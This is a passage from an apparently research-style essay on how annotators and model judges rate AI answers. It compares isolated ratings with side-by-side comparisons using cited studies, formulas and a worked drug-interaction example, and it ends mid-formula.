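| Can annotators see the quality? | "Does this answer leave out anything the user needs to know? If so, what?" | Compare the replies with an expert's list of omissions |
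| Do they know which direction is better? | "Would this answer be better if it were longer, shorter or neither?" | Count how many annotators agree, and compare the majority view with the developer's aim |
| Do they know what is typical, best and worst? | "Do you have any idea how complete this answer is for a question of this kind?" | Average the replies from 1 to 4 |

A high score on the last item combined with poor detection on the first means that annotators feel able to judge a quality they can't see, so the developer should treat that quality as hidden or in need of a comparison. Agreement between annotators can't replace the detection item. In the study by Singhal and colleagues, physicians who rated the same answer alone agreed well on whether it missed important content, but people can also agree because they have all overlooked the same thing.

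Annotators should answer these items after giving their rating, as Hsee's students did, because the questions can change the judgment. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked 98 business students to divide 100% of importance among a list of car features before rating a car they had read about. Some students got a list of nine features, and others got only the three in the description. Both lists also included "all other attributes". Students with the long list gave the three described features 34.7% of the importance, while those with the short list gave them 80.8%. The students with the long list also rated the car lower.

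The wording of the rating scale can also hide a quality. The clearest example comes mainly from model judges. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) had two models score AI answers to medical questions for harmful omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a detailed protocol that checked each answer for six to eight critical actions, while Gemini 3 Flash used a simpler rubric with a scale from 0 to 4. Of 551 answers that Claude marked down, Gemini gave 86.6% a zero, meaning no harm from omission.

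Both judges had a reference answer, so Gemini had something to compare each answer with. Gringras blames the simpler rubric, under which an answer counts as harmless if it gives the user a workable way forward. Two physicians who used that rubric on 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The study changed the judge as well as the instructions, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the rubric. Still, a developer who finds that omissions barely affect ratings should check what the scale measures before blaming evaluability.

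### The slope test

A questionnaire records what annotators think they can judge. To find out what affects their ratings, a developer can adapt the study in which Hsee and colleagues varied Jane's exam score. The developer writes two or more versions of an answer that differ in one quality and gives each version to a separate group. All groups use the same scale, and nobody sees more than one version. The slope is the change in the average rating for each step in quality:

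slope = (average for best version − average for worst version) / number of steps between them

In the exam study, the slope per 100 exam points was about 0.24 for students without a standard and about 1.75 for those who knew the range. A quality that people can judge alone should have a clear slope from the start, while one that needs a comparison or stays hidden should have a slope close to zero.

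The versions must differ in nothing else. For example, adding a warning also makes an answer longer, so the version without the warning needs a harmless sentence of about the same length.

The groups must also be large enough, because a small study can easily miss a real slope. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d rating points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

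n = 15.7 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings within a group. If s is 1.5 on a seven-point scale, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 140 people per version. With 25 people per version, about as many as in the exam study, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.2 points.

A flat slope has several possible causes, and extra groups of annotators can help tell them apart. One group gets each answer with a note that states its value on the quality, such as "this answer leaves out one known risk". Another also gets the typical, best and worst values. If the note alone makes the ratings diverge, annotators care about the quality but hadn't noticed it. If the ratings diverge only when annotators also know what is typical, they lacked a standard to judge it by.

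Extra information should matter only where annotators lack it. Hsee and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Beattie and Baron in which changing the range affected judgments of unfamiliar things but not familiar ones. The notes can also create a slope by themselves, since pointing out a flaw may make annotators think the researcher wants a lower score. Giving another group a note about a trivial feature would show how large that effect is.

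If the slope stays flat even with full information, annotators may not care about the quality, or they may disagree about which direction is better. If half of them want longer answers and half want shorter ones, the average rating may stay flat even though length strongly affects each person's rating. The questionnaire item about direction is better evidence of such disagreement than a wide spread of ratings, because Hsee and colleagues also expect a wide spread when people have no idea what a value means.

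Another way to measure evaluability is by how much judgments made alone differ from judgments made side by side, as *On the Evaluability of Effort* does for people's sense of how hard a task is. But a developer who defines evaluability by that gap can't use evaluability to predict the gap. The questionnaire and the slope test avoid this circularity because they need only judgments made alone.

### A worked example: a missing drug interaction

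Omissions are a good test case because they are common and can be dangerous. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI medical advice.

Suppose a user who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks what to buy at a pharmacy for a sore back. The answer recommends ibuprofen, gives a normal dose and lists symptoms that need a doctor. It doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with sertraline raises the risk of stomach bleeding.

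Annotators without medical training probably can't tell that the warning is missing. Almost anyone would want to hear about a serious risk, but these annotators don't know which warnings a good answer would include. Pharmacists do know, so they should be able to judge the omission from a single answer, while lay annotators should need a second answer that mentions the interaction. If the second answer leaves it out too, they won't notice the omission.

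Next, a few dozen people from each pool fill out the questionnaire, rating the answer and then listing anything important that is missing. If the prediction is right, most pharmacists will mention the interaction and few lay annotators will. The lay annotators may still give themselves a 3 or a 4 for knowing how complete the answer is.

For the slope test, the developer writes two versions of the answer, one with a sentence about the risk of bleeding and the other with an equally long sentence about ibuprofen's brand names. Suppose, using invented figures, that separate groups of lay annotators give the two versions average ratings of 5.6 and 5.5, while pharmacists give them 5.7 and 3.9. The omission then lowers the pharmacists' ratings much more. If two more lay groups are told in a note whether the answer mentions the interaction, and their averages are 5.6 and 4.1, lay annotators care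 about the risk but hadn't noticed that it was missing. If the first two lay groups had differed by 1.5 points without the note, the prediction would have been wrong.

The test needs fewer people when the raters are pharmacists. If the developer expects the pharmacists' average ratings to differ by at least 1.5 points between versions, and the standard deviation is again 1.5, about 16 pharmacists per version are enough.

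Comparing two answers can reveal the omission to a lay annotator, but not whether the extra warning is true. An answer that warned of a nonexistent interaction would also make the other answer look incomplete. Annotators can therefore judge completeness by comparison only as well as they can check the added material.

### Predictions to test

The predictions below all come from theory. They apply to annotators who read the language fluently, know little about the topic, and use a search engine only when something seems wrong. With different annotators, several rows could move to another group.

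| Quality | Predicted group | Reason | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Can be judged alone | Readers see mistakes and know what good grammar looks like | Separate groups rate clean and error-filled versions about the same, though people who see both prefer the clean one |
| Refusal | Can be judged alone | There are two possible values, and people know both | A refusal and a full answer get similar ratings alone but very different ones side by side |
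| Obeying a stated format | Can be judged alone | The prompt supplies the standard | Annotators who see one answer often fail to report an obvious breach |
| Truth of a familiar claim | Can be judged alone | Annotators already know the fact | Separate groups rate true and false versions about the same |
| Useful detail | Needs a comparison | Annotators see the detail but don't know how much to expect | Removing detail lowers isolated ratings as much as side-by-side ratings |
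| Completeness and omissions | Needs a comparison with an answer that contains the missing point | Nothing in the answer marks the gap | Most annotators name the missing point without seeing a second answer |
| Whether the length is right | Needs a comparison with an answer of similar content | A shorter answer exposes padding | Padding lowers isolated ratings as much as side-by-side ratings |
| Truth of an unfamiliar claim that a search could settle | Needs a comparison with an answer that contradicts it | The contradiction gives annotators a reason to search | Annotators who see one answer look up the claim just as often |
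| Truth of an unfamiliar claim that a search can't settle | Hidden even side by side | Neither answer shows which claim is true | With tone and length equal, annotators choose the true claim clearly more than half the time |
| Whether stated confidence matches the model's grounds | Hidden even side by side | The answers don't include the model's record of being right | Without seeing that record, annotators consistently prefer the answer whose confidence matches it |

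## Running the same answers through both protocols

To test these predictions, a developer needs isolated ratings and side-by-side comparisons of the same answers. Bansal and colleagues collected both for their Alpaca answers and found that the two protocols disagreed on about 60% of pairs. That figure overstates how often the protocols contradict each other, because it also counts pairs that tied under one and had a winner under the other.

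The human part of the study used 500 pairs of answers. The researchers hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Four people rated each answer alone, and four others compared each pair. The researchers then combined three people's judgments into one result, using the majority vote for comparisons. For ratings, they averaged the three scores and rounded to a whole number. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie.

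GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as a model judge, rated and compared the answers in about 42,000 pairs. Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its tables give them this way round.)

### Ties and reversals

The table shows how the human results line up, as percentages of the 500 pairs.

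| Result of the isolated ratings | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 wins | Comparison: answer 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Pairs that tied under one protocol but had a winner under the other add up to 45.0% of all pairs, or about three quarters of all the disagreement. Some of these ties come from the method. For instance, average scores of 5.67 and 6.33 both round to 6, while the comparison form asked people to use the tie option sparingly.

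Reversals, in which the two protocols produce different winners, are stronger evidence that the protocols conflict. They make up 14.2% of all pairs. Both protocols produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and about 34% of those were reversals. If ratings and comparisons were unrelated, about half would be reversals. Because only about 207 pairs had a winner under both protocols, the 34% figure has a margin of error of 6 to 7 percentage points.

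GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more ties and fewer reversals. For 49.1% of its pairs, only one protocol gave a tie. Reversals made up 8.9% of all its pairs and 38% of the pairs that had a winner under both protocols. GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 50% of pairs.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

People also disagree when they all use the same protocol. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparison against the combined choice of the other three. They gave a full point for the same result and half a point if only one side had called a tie. By this measure, agreement was 62.7%.

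Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1% (40.6% for exact matches plus half of 45.0%). By this measure, comparisons agreed with ratings about as well as they agreed with other comparisons, which scored 62.7%. However, the first score compares three people's judgments with three people's, while the second compares three people's with one person's. Combining three judgments removes some noise, so if the protocol had no effect, the first score should have been noticeably higher than the second. The protocol may therefore have some real effect, but the study can't show how large it is.

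Both scores are also low. People answering at random would score roughly 55% if ties were about as common as in this study. The answers in many pairs were probably too similar in quality to rank reliably. When ratings and comparisons had opposite winners, the two answers' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when both had the same winner. A single annotator's rating of an answer differed from the combined rating of three others by 1.08 points.

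The result varied little depending on which three of the four annotators were combined, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. But any two different groups of three share two members, so this doesn't show what result a new set of annotators would have produced.

Even one person's preferences can change within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeats, with 73.9% agreement when their original preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The protocol was the same both times, so researchers who compare protocols without repeating judgments under the same one could easily mistake this instability for an effect of the protocol.

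### Adding a second answer without changing the scale

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to score both answers side by side for 500 pairs. The preferences implied by these scores disagreed with those implied by isolated ratings on 58% of pairs, almost as often as direct comparisons did. If the disagreement came mainly from choosing instead of scoring, it should have shrunk when people scored the two answers together. The researchers conclude that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two answers.

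This is the study's most direct evidence that seeing the second answer matters, but it lacks a baseline because nobody collected a second set of isolated ratings from new annotators. Seeing the second answer adds only 3 percentage points of disagreement if two isolated sets would disagree on 55% of pairs, but 23 points if they would disagree on 35%.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset by Wang and colleagues, annotators saw two answers, scored each for helpfulness, and then stated a preference. The difference between the two scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that scores and choices mostly agree when people see both answers. Together with the 58% from the Alpaca study, it also suggests that disagreement comes mainly from seeing a second answer, not from the response scale.

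However, the correlation is probably higher than it would be if different people gave the scores and the choices. Annotators who have just scored one answer higher may feel obliged to choose it. Wang and colleagues also cleaned the preferences by averaging the three most similar ones for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody in the study rated an answer in isolation, so the dataset can't show which qualities matter less to people when they see only one answer.

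### When training and testing use the same protocol

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of protocol changes which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They then used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. Human annotators judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate compared with picking answers at random.

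| How people judged the answers | Gain with the reward model trained on ratings | Gain with the reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Side-by-side comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |

Under each protocol, the reward model trained on that kind of judgment gained more than the other one. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the difference of 0.7 points in the isolated ratings could easily be chance. The difference of 5.9 points in the comparisons is less likely to be chance.

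The loss function doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In a further test, the researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss. The model trained on comparisons still scored higher when evaluated by comparisons (47.3% to 45%), and the one trained on ratings still scored higher when evaluated by ratings (46% to 42%).

A developer who trains and tests under one protocol may therefore see an improvement that wouldn't appear under the other. But the experiment can't show that training on human ratings would produce a different system from training on human comparisons, because all the training feedback came from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

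### Which qualities gained weight

In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to annotators rating denser answers higher but preferring accuracy when they compare two answers. Their evidence is a small exercise in which people explained their judgments of answers to 50 prompts. The paper prints three of the pairs on which the protocols disagreed, and two of them conflict with the claim.

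One of the two prompts asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling, with strict rules about how to use two names. The shorter answer broke some of the rules, and the longer one, a story about sharing an orange, broke more. Rated alone, the shorter answer got a 4 and the story got a 2, and the annotators listed the rules the story broke. Side by side, the story won two votes to one. An annotator who chose it called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison".

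The other prompt asked what *Age of Empires* is and supplied a paragraph about the video game. One answer summarised the paragraph, while the other copied it until it ran out of space. The summary got the higher rating, 5 against 4, and one annotator complained that the copy "simply copies the input". But all three people who saw both answers chose the copy because it had more detail.

The third pair fits the claim better. The prompt asked the model to write a question about how often something happens without giving away the answer. The ratings were close, at 6 and 7. In the side-by-side comparison, two of the three annotators chose the answer rated 6, and both said it followed the instructions more closely.

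In the peeling and *Age of Empires* examples, judges gave more weight to detail and interest when they compared answers side by side, and more weight to broken instructions when they rated each answer alone. This fits the predictions for stated formats and useful detail, but three hand-picked examples can't confirm them. In a larger sample, the answers people preferred in comparisons averaged 49.5 words, the same as the answers they rejected, and longer answers didn't get higher ratings either.

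### Designing a better pilot

The study used answers written by Alpaca and did not control how they differed. If an answer was both more detailed and more accurate than its rival, nobody can tell which quality led raters to choose it. A pilot should use edited answers. For each version of an answer, the developer tosses a coin for every quality to decide whether that version gets the better or the worse value. Over a few dozen prompts, the qualities will be nearly uncorrelated, so an analysis can separate their effects.

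Some pairs should set a quality that people can judge in a single answer against one that they can judge only by comparison. For example, one answer to the question about ibuprofen and sertraline (A) can warn about stomach bleeding but contain several grammatical mistakes, while the other (B) has perfect grammar but no warning. If the predictions hold, annotators without medical training will rate B higher when they see each answer alone, and A will do better relative to B when they see both.

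The developer then assigns annotators at random to isolated rating, side-by-side rating or side-by-side comparison. People who rate in isolation should see only one version of the answer to each prompt, or they will compare it with the version they remember. Analysing their early and late ratings separately is also worthwhile. If experience teaches annotators what a typical answer looks like, qualities that are hard to judge should have more influence on their ratings as they work through the task.

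The alternative is to have the same people use both protocols, which removes differences in taste between groups. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts judged each painting on composition, colour and three other dimensions, both by scoring it from 1 to 5 and by comparing it with other paintings of the same type. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from scores (0.697). The gap tended to be larger for subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. Comparisons may give more consistent results, at least for images. But the experts judged one dimension at a time, so the study doesn't show how much each dimension would count in an overall judgment. With AI answers, people who use both protocols may remember their first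 verdict. If a pilot uses the same people twice, half should start with each protocol, and several days should pass before they switch.

### Measuring the noise

A pilot needs a noise baseline for each protocol, and the simplest way to get one is to split each group of annotators in half at random. The developer combines the judgments within each half and counts how often the halves disagree. For a given pair of answers, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that half a group using isolated ratings produces a win for the first answer, a tie or a win for the second. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the same chances for half a group using comparisons. The rates of disagreement are then:

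- between two halves that both use isolated ratings: 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)
- between two halves that both use comparisons: 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + q₃²)
- between one half from each protocol: 1 − (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃)

Subtracting the average of the two rates within protocols from the rate between protocols leaves the part due to the protocol:

excess = ½[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²]

The excess disagreement is zero only if both protocols give each result the same chance. Suppose the chances of a win for the first answer, a tie and a win for the second are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 with ratings, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 with comparisons. The two protocols will disagree 68% of the time. Two halves that both use ratings will disagree 66% of the time, and two that both use comparisons will disagree 62% of the time, so the excess over their average is 4 percentage points. All of it comes from the ratings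 producing more ties and fewer wins for the first answer.

Split halves measure noise between people, so the developer should also repeat some items to measure how stable each person's judgments are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated pairs of answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in existing scores and found a person who had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative.

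*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers a good model for the repeats. Its annotators judged how similar two answers were, and they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in the opposite order. Other pairs contained the same answer twice, to catch inattentive annotators. Agreement between annotators varied by quality (0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect), so a pilot should include repeats for every quality it tests.

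Dropping inconsistent annotators can bias the results as well as reduce noise. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that it changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because inconsistent people tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The developer should set the rules for excluding people before the pilot starts and apply them equally to every group.

### Testing for a reversal

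Hsee used a t statistic to test whether a preference differs between joint and separate evaluation. It compares the gap between two options when people see both with the gap when different people see each one:

t = [(M_JA − M_JB) − (M_SA − M_SB)] / √(S_J²/N_J + S_SA²/N_SA + S_SB²/N_SB)

M is an average rating, S² a variance and N a number of people. In the subscripts, J stands for joint evaluation, S for separate evaluation, and A and B for the two options. People in the joint group rate both options, so S_J² is the variance across people of the difference between their ratings of A and B.

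Suppose 60 people rate answers A and B side by side and give them averages of 5.4 and 4.6. Another 60 rate only A, at 4.5 on average, and 60 more rate only B, at 5.3. If all three variances are 2.25, then:

t = (0.8 + 0.8) / √(3 × 2.25/60) ≈ 4.8

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level, so the preference shifted, but this doesn't show that it reversed. A gap of 1.7 points side by side and 0.1 in isolation would give the same t, although A would win both times. To claim a full reversal, the developer must also test each gap separately. Here both gaps are significant, with t at about 4.1 for the side-by-side ratings and −2.9 for the isolated ones. Hsee's music dictionary experiment didn't quite meet this standard. The shift in preference was highly significant (t = 4.56), but the preference for the smaller dictionary among students who saw only one was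 not significant (t = 1.69).

This test needs more people than a slope test. If the standard deviation s is the same in all three groups, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points requires about 23.5 × s² / d² people per group. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 53 people per group for a one-point shift and 212 for a half-point shift.

The formula needs ratings from both arrangements, so it works for side-by-side ratings but not for choices. It also covers only one pair of answers. To draw conclusions about a quality in general, the developer has to use many prompts and allow for differences between them.

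### Comparing weights across protocols

A regression can estimate the weight of every quality at once. For ratings, the developer fits:

rating = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the answer has the better value of the first quality and 0 if it has the worse one, and w₁ is the number of points that the better value adds. The constant a should differ between annotators, because some are more generous than others. For comparisons without ties, the developer fits a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers:

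P(first answer wins) = σ(b + v₁(x₁ − y₁) + v₂(x₂ − y₂) + …)

The x values describe the first answer and the y values describe the second. The constant b measures any tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer slightly more often, in 41.6% of pairs against 36.5% for the first, but this may be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

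The developer can't compare w₁ with v₁ directly, because w₁ is in rating points and v₁ is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. Every v also shrinks if annotators choose more randomly, even if they care about the same things as before. If a quality's true importance is u, its rating weight is k × u, where k depends on how people use the scale, and its comparison weight is u / s, where s measures how noisy the choices are. Dividing one weight by another from the same protocol cancels k or s, so w₁/w₂ and v₁/v₂ should be equal unless the protocol changes how much the qualities matter relative to each other.

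The figures below are invented, but they show how to read the results for the ibuprofen answers.

| Protocol | Weight of good grammar | Weight of the warning | Warning divided by grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated rating | 0.8 points | 0.2 points | 0.25 |
| Side-by-side rating | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 1.29 |
| Side-by-side comparison | 1.0 log-odds | 1.4 log-odds | 1.40 |

The ratio rises sharply when annotators see a second answer and hardly changes when they choose between the two answers instead of scoring them. A developer with these results should show annotators two answers but could keep the rating scale. If the ratio had stayed near 0.25 for side-by-side ratings and risen only when annotators chose between answers, the response scale would have caused the increase.

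A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so the developer should divide by the weight of a quality that clearly matters under every protocol. To find the margin of error, the developer can resample the annotators and prompts with replacement about a thousand times and recalculate the ratio each time. If most answers get a 6 or a 7, a regression designed for ordered categories will fit better than one that treats the scores as ordinary numbers.

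*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a logistic regression of this kind to predict people's choices from differences between answers on 12 features. It correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose judgments it hadn't been trained on. But the answers were unedited, so some of the features may be correlated, and the training penalised large weights. Both are acceptable for prediction but can distort the ratio between two weights.

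### Using data that already exist

Before paying for a pilot, a developer could look for a protocol effect in existing data. The most promising dataset is from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). For each of 50 prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of answers. Jiang and colleagues used these 31,250 judgments to test how well models' scores match people's. With 25 judgments per item instead of four, a researcher could split the annotators in half and calculate the excess disagreement for every pair whose answers also have ratings.

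The prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, have no single right answer. The data could help show whether people give useful detail more weight when they compare answers side by side, but testing correctness requires prompts with checkable answers.

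## Correctness and honesty: what a second answer reveals

When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but comparing them does not reveal an error they share. How much a comparison helps with correctness therefore depends on how often answers share errors and on what annotators do when they notice a conflict.

### How often a contradiction exposes an error

Suppose a model answers questions about whether museums open on Mondays, and 20% of its answers are wrong. An annotator sees two answers to each question. If the errors are independent, both answers are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs. But suppose the answers often rely on the same outdated web pages, so that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 80% of the time. Both are then wrong in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of pairs.

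| What the annotator sees | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers | 64% | 76% |
| Two answers that contradict each other | 32% | 8% |
| Two answers with the same error | 4% | 16% |

When errors are independent, 36% of pairs contain a wrong answer, and readers can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong in 89% of those pairs. Shared errors lower the share of pairs with a wrong answer to 24%, but only a third of those pairs contain a contradiction.

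Agreement between two answers is also weaker evidence that they are correct when they share errors. Matching answers are wrong 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 17% of the time if their errors are shared, which is only slightly better than the 20% for a single answer.

In general, if e is the error rate and c is the chance that the second answer is wrong when the first one is, then:

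share of pairs with a contradiction = 2e(1 − c)

This formula covers questions with only two possible answers. When a question has more, such as what year a bridge opened, two answers can contradict each other and both be wrong, so annotators can't assume that one of them is right.

When two answers contradict each other and annotators guess which is right because they can't look up the fact, a reward model can't learn anything about correctness from their choices. If they choose the better-written answer instead, it learns to favour good writing.

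Different AI models often make the same errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems and found that errors were "remarkably consistent" across models. Two answers from the same model probably share even more errors. People also tended to make mistakes on the same problems as the models, and those who got a problem wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it a second time. An annotator may therefore already believe a false claim in one of the answers and choose that answer because of it.

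### What readers do with a contradiction

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants made a first guess and then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read, and they weren't allowed to search.

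When the passages agreed, people nearly always believed them. Of the 19 participants who guessed correctly and then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer: all three who read one passage, all seven who read two, and eight of the nine who read three. These groups are tiny, but they show no sign that reading a second passage with the same error protects people from believing it.

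Conflicting passages made some people read more carefully. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. But when Lee and colleagues adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first, people who read conflicting passages scored higher. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, where some participants followed the majority. Of the 16 who had guessed correctly and then read two wrong passages and one right one, 11 switched to the wrong answer.

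Some participants who noticed the conflict chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent", or the one that matched what they already believed. None of these reasons is good evidence that a passage about Nobel prizes is correct. The experiment used only one question, and its participants were readers, not annotators choosing the better answer. Still, it suggests that a contradiction makes people more careful but doesn't give them the information to tell which answer is right.

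People rating a single answer in isolation can also catch errors when the answer contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent. Several participants noticed the inconsistency in a reply about whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

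### Translators who could check the source

The best direct evidence that a second answer helps people judge accuracy comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations of news articles and give each error a category and a severity. The translators did this both for one translation at a time and for two translations of the same passage side by side. The same three people judged each translation both ways, so differences in taste between groups can't explain the results.

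Two translation systems often make the same mistake in the same passage. The table shows how consistently translators marked the same words as an error in both translations.

| Translations being compared | Marked one at a time | Marked in side-by-side pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, shown together | 26.8% | 67.5% |
| Chinese to English, not shown together | 26.8% | 46.9% |
| English to German, shown together | 45.1% | 78.7% |
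| English to German, not shown together | 45.6% | 63.5% |

Translators who saw one translation at a time often penalised one system for a mistake and overlooked the same mistake in the other. Seeing both translations together made them far more consistent.

Some of that improvement must have another cause, because consistency also rose by 18 to 20 percentage points for translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with pairs sharpened the translators' standards. The translators also had another year of experience, since they marked the single translations in 2023 and the pairs in 2024. If practice and experience affected all the translations equally, seeing both translations at once accounts for about 21 points of the increase in Chinese to English and 16 points in English to German.

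Other results suggest that translators sometimes found more errors side by side, which consistency alone doesn't show. They marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English pairs, while the mix of errors in English to German hardly changed. Part of the increase came from mistakes they had previously labelled as terminology or style problems. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one Chinese-to-English system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the single translations. They had picked the system with the largest increase, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

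Side-by-side marking also raised the share of tied pairs, from 7.4% to 16.6% in Chinese-to-English translation and from 6.9% to 11.5% in English-to-German. Some of the differences translators recorded when marking one translation at a time may therefore have been noise. If a translator notices a shared mistake in only one of two equally good translations, the other gets a better score by luck.

The translators always had the source text, so they could check every sentence and find an error even when both translations contained it. An annotator reading two answers about a museum has no source to check unless the protocol includes one. The study therefore shows what a second answer can do under favourable conditions, with skilled judges, a source text and an instruction to mark every error.

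### Errors that survive a comparison

Annotators who only give an overall score may pay little attention to factual errors, even when they see two answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now old. One group of annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt lowered it much less.

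Both groups rated answers side by side, two at a time. The study collected no ratings of answers seen alone, so it can't show whether seeing a second answer made factual errors count for more. It does show that errors can count for little even when people have a second answer. Some prompts contained an article to summarise, so annotators could have checked those summaries against it. The overall scores don't show whether annotators missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

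A second experiment showed that annotators do miss errors, especially in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. The annotators reported fewer errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

Annotators' judgments of accuracy also depended on their general impression of the answer. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

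In a later study, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each of 100 prompts. They planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer of each pair and corrected any obvious errors in the other. Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called a tie in 18% of cases, and when they chose one, they preferred the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time.

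Annotators chose the more accurate answer in about 63% of all judgments, chose the less accurate one in 19%, and called the rest ties. Their 76.8% score on the untied pairs is what they would have got by knowing the right choice in 54% of those pairs and guessing in the rest. The two answers came from the same model and were similar in style and quality, so annotators had little reason to prefer the wrong one for its tone or polish. People may well do worse when answers differ more in style. The study has no ratings of each answer on its own, so it can't show how much seeing a second answer helped.

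People also report errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had crowdworkers mark errors in texts generated from data. The researchers checked 108 of those marks and judged only 45.3% to be correct, although the workers had passed a qualification task. A developer who counts reported errors may therefore penalise true statements.

People don't necessarily use citations to check answers. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes by people who had compared two answers from AI systems that could search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly associated with winning. These are correlations, so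 the citations may not have caused the votes, but they provide no evidence that voters checked the pages.

Experts may be less impressed by the number of citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between answers to scientific questions. After adjusting for length and unique content, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the difference between an answer's citation count and its rival's lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. The same increase for variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

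In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Readers can see that fault in a single answer. Hou and colleagues didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results don't show that experts catch false citations.

### One wrong sentence among many

An annotator who finds an error must still decide how much it matters. For summaries, researchers usually define faithfulness strictly, so that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If s is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, the strict verdict on a summary of n sentences is:

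strict = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A more lenient judge might go by the average:

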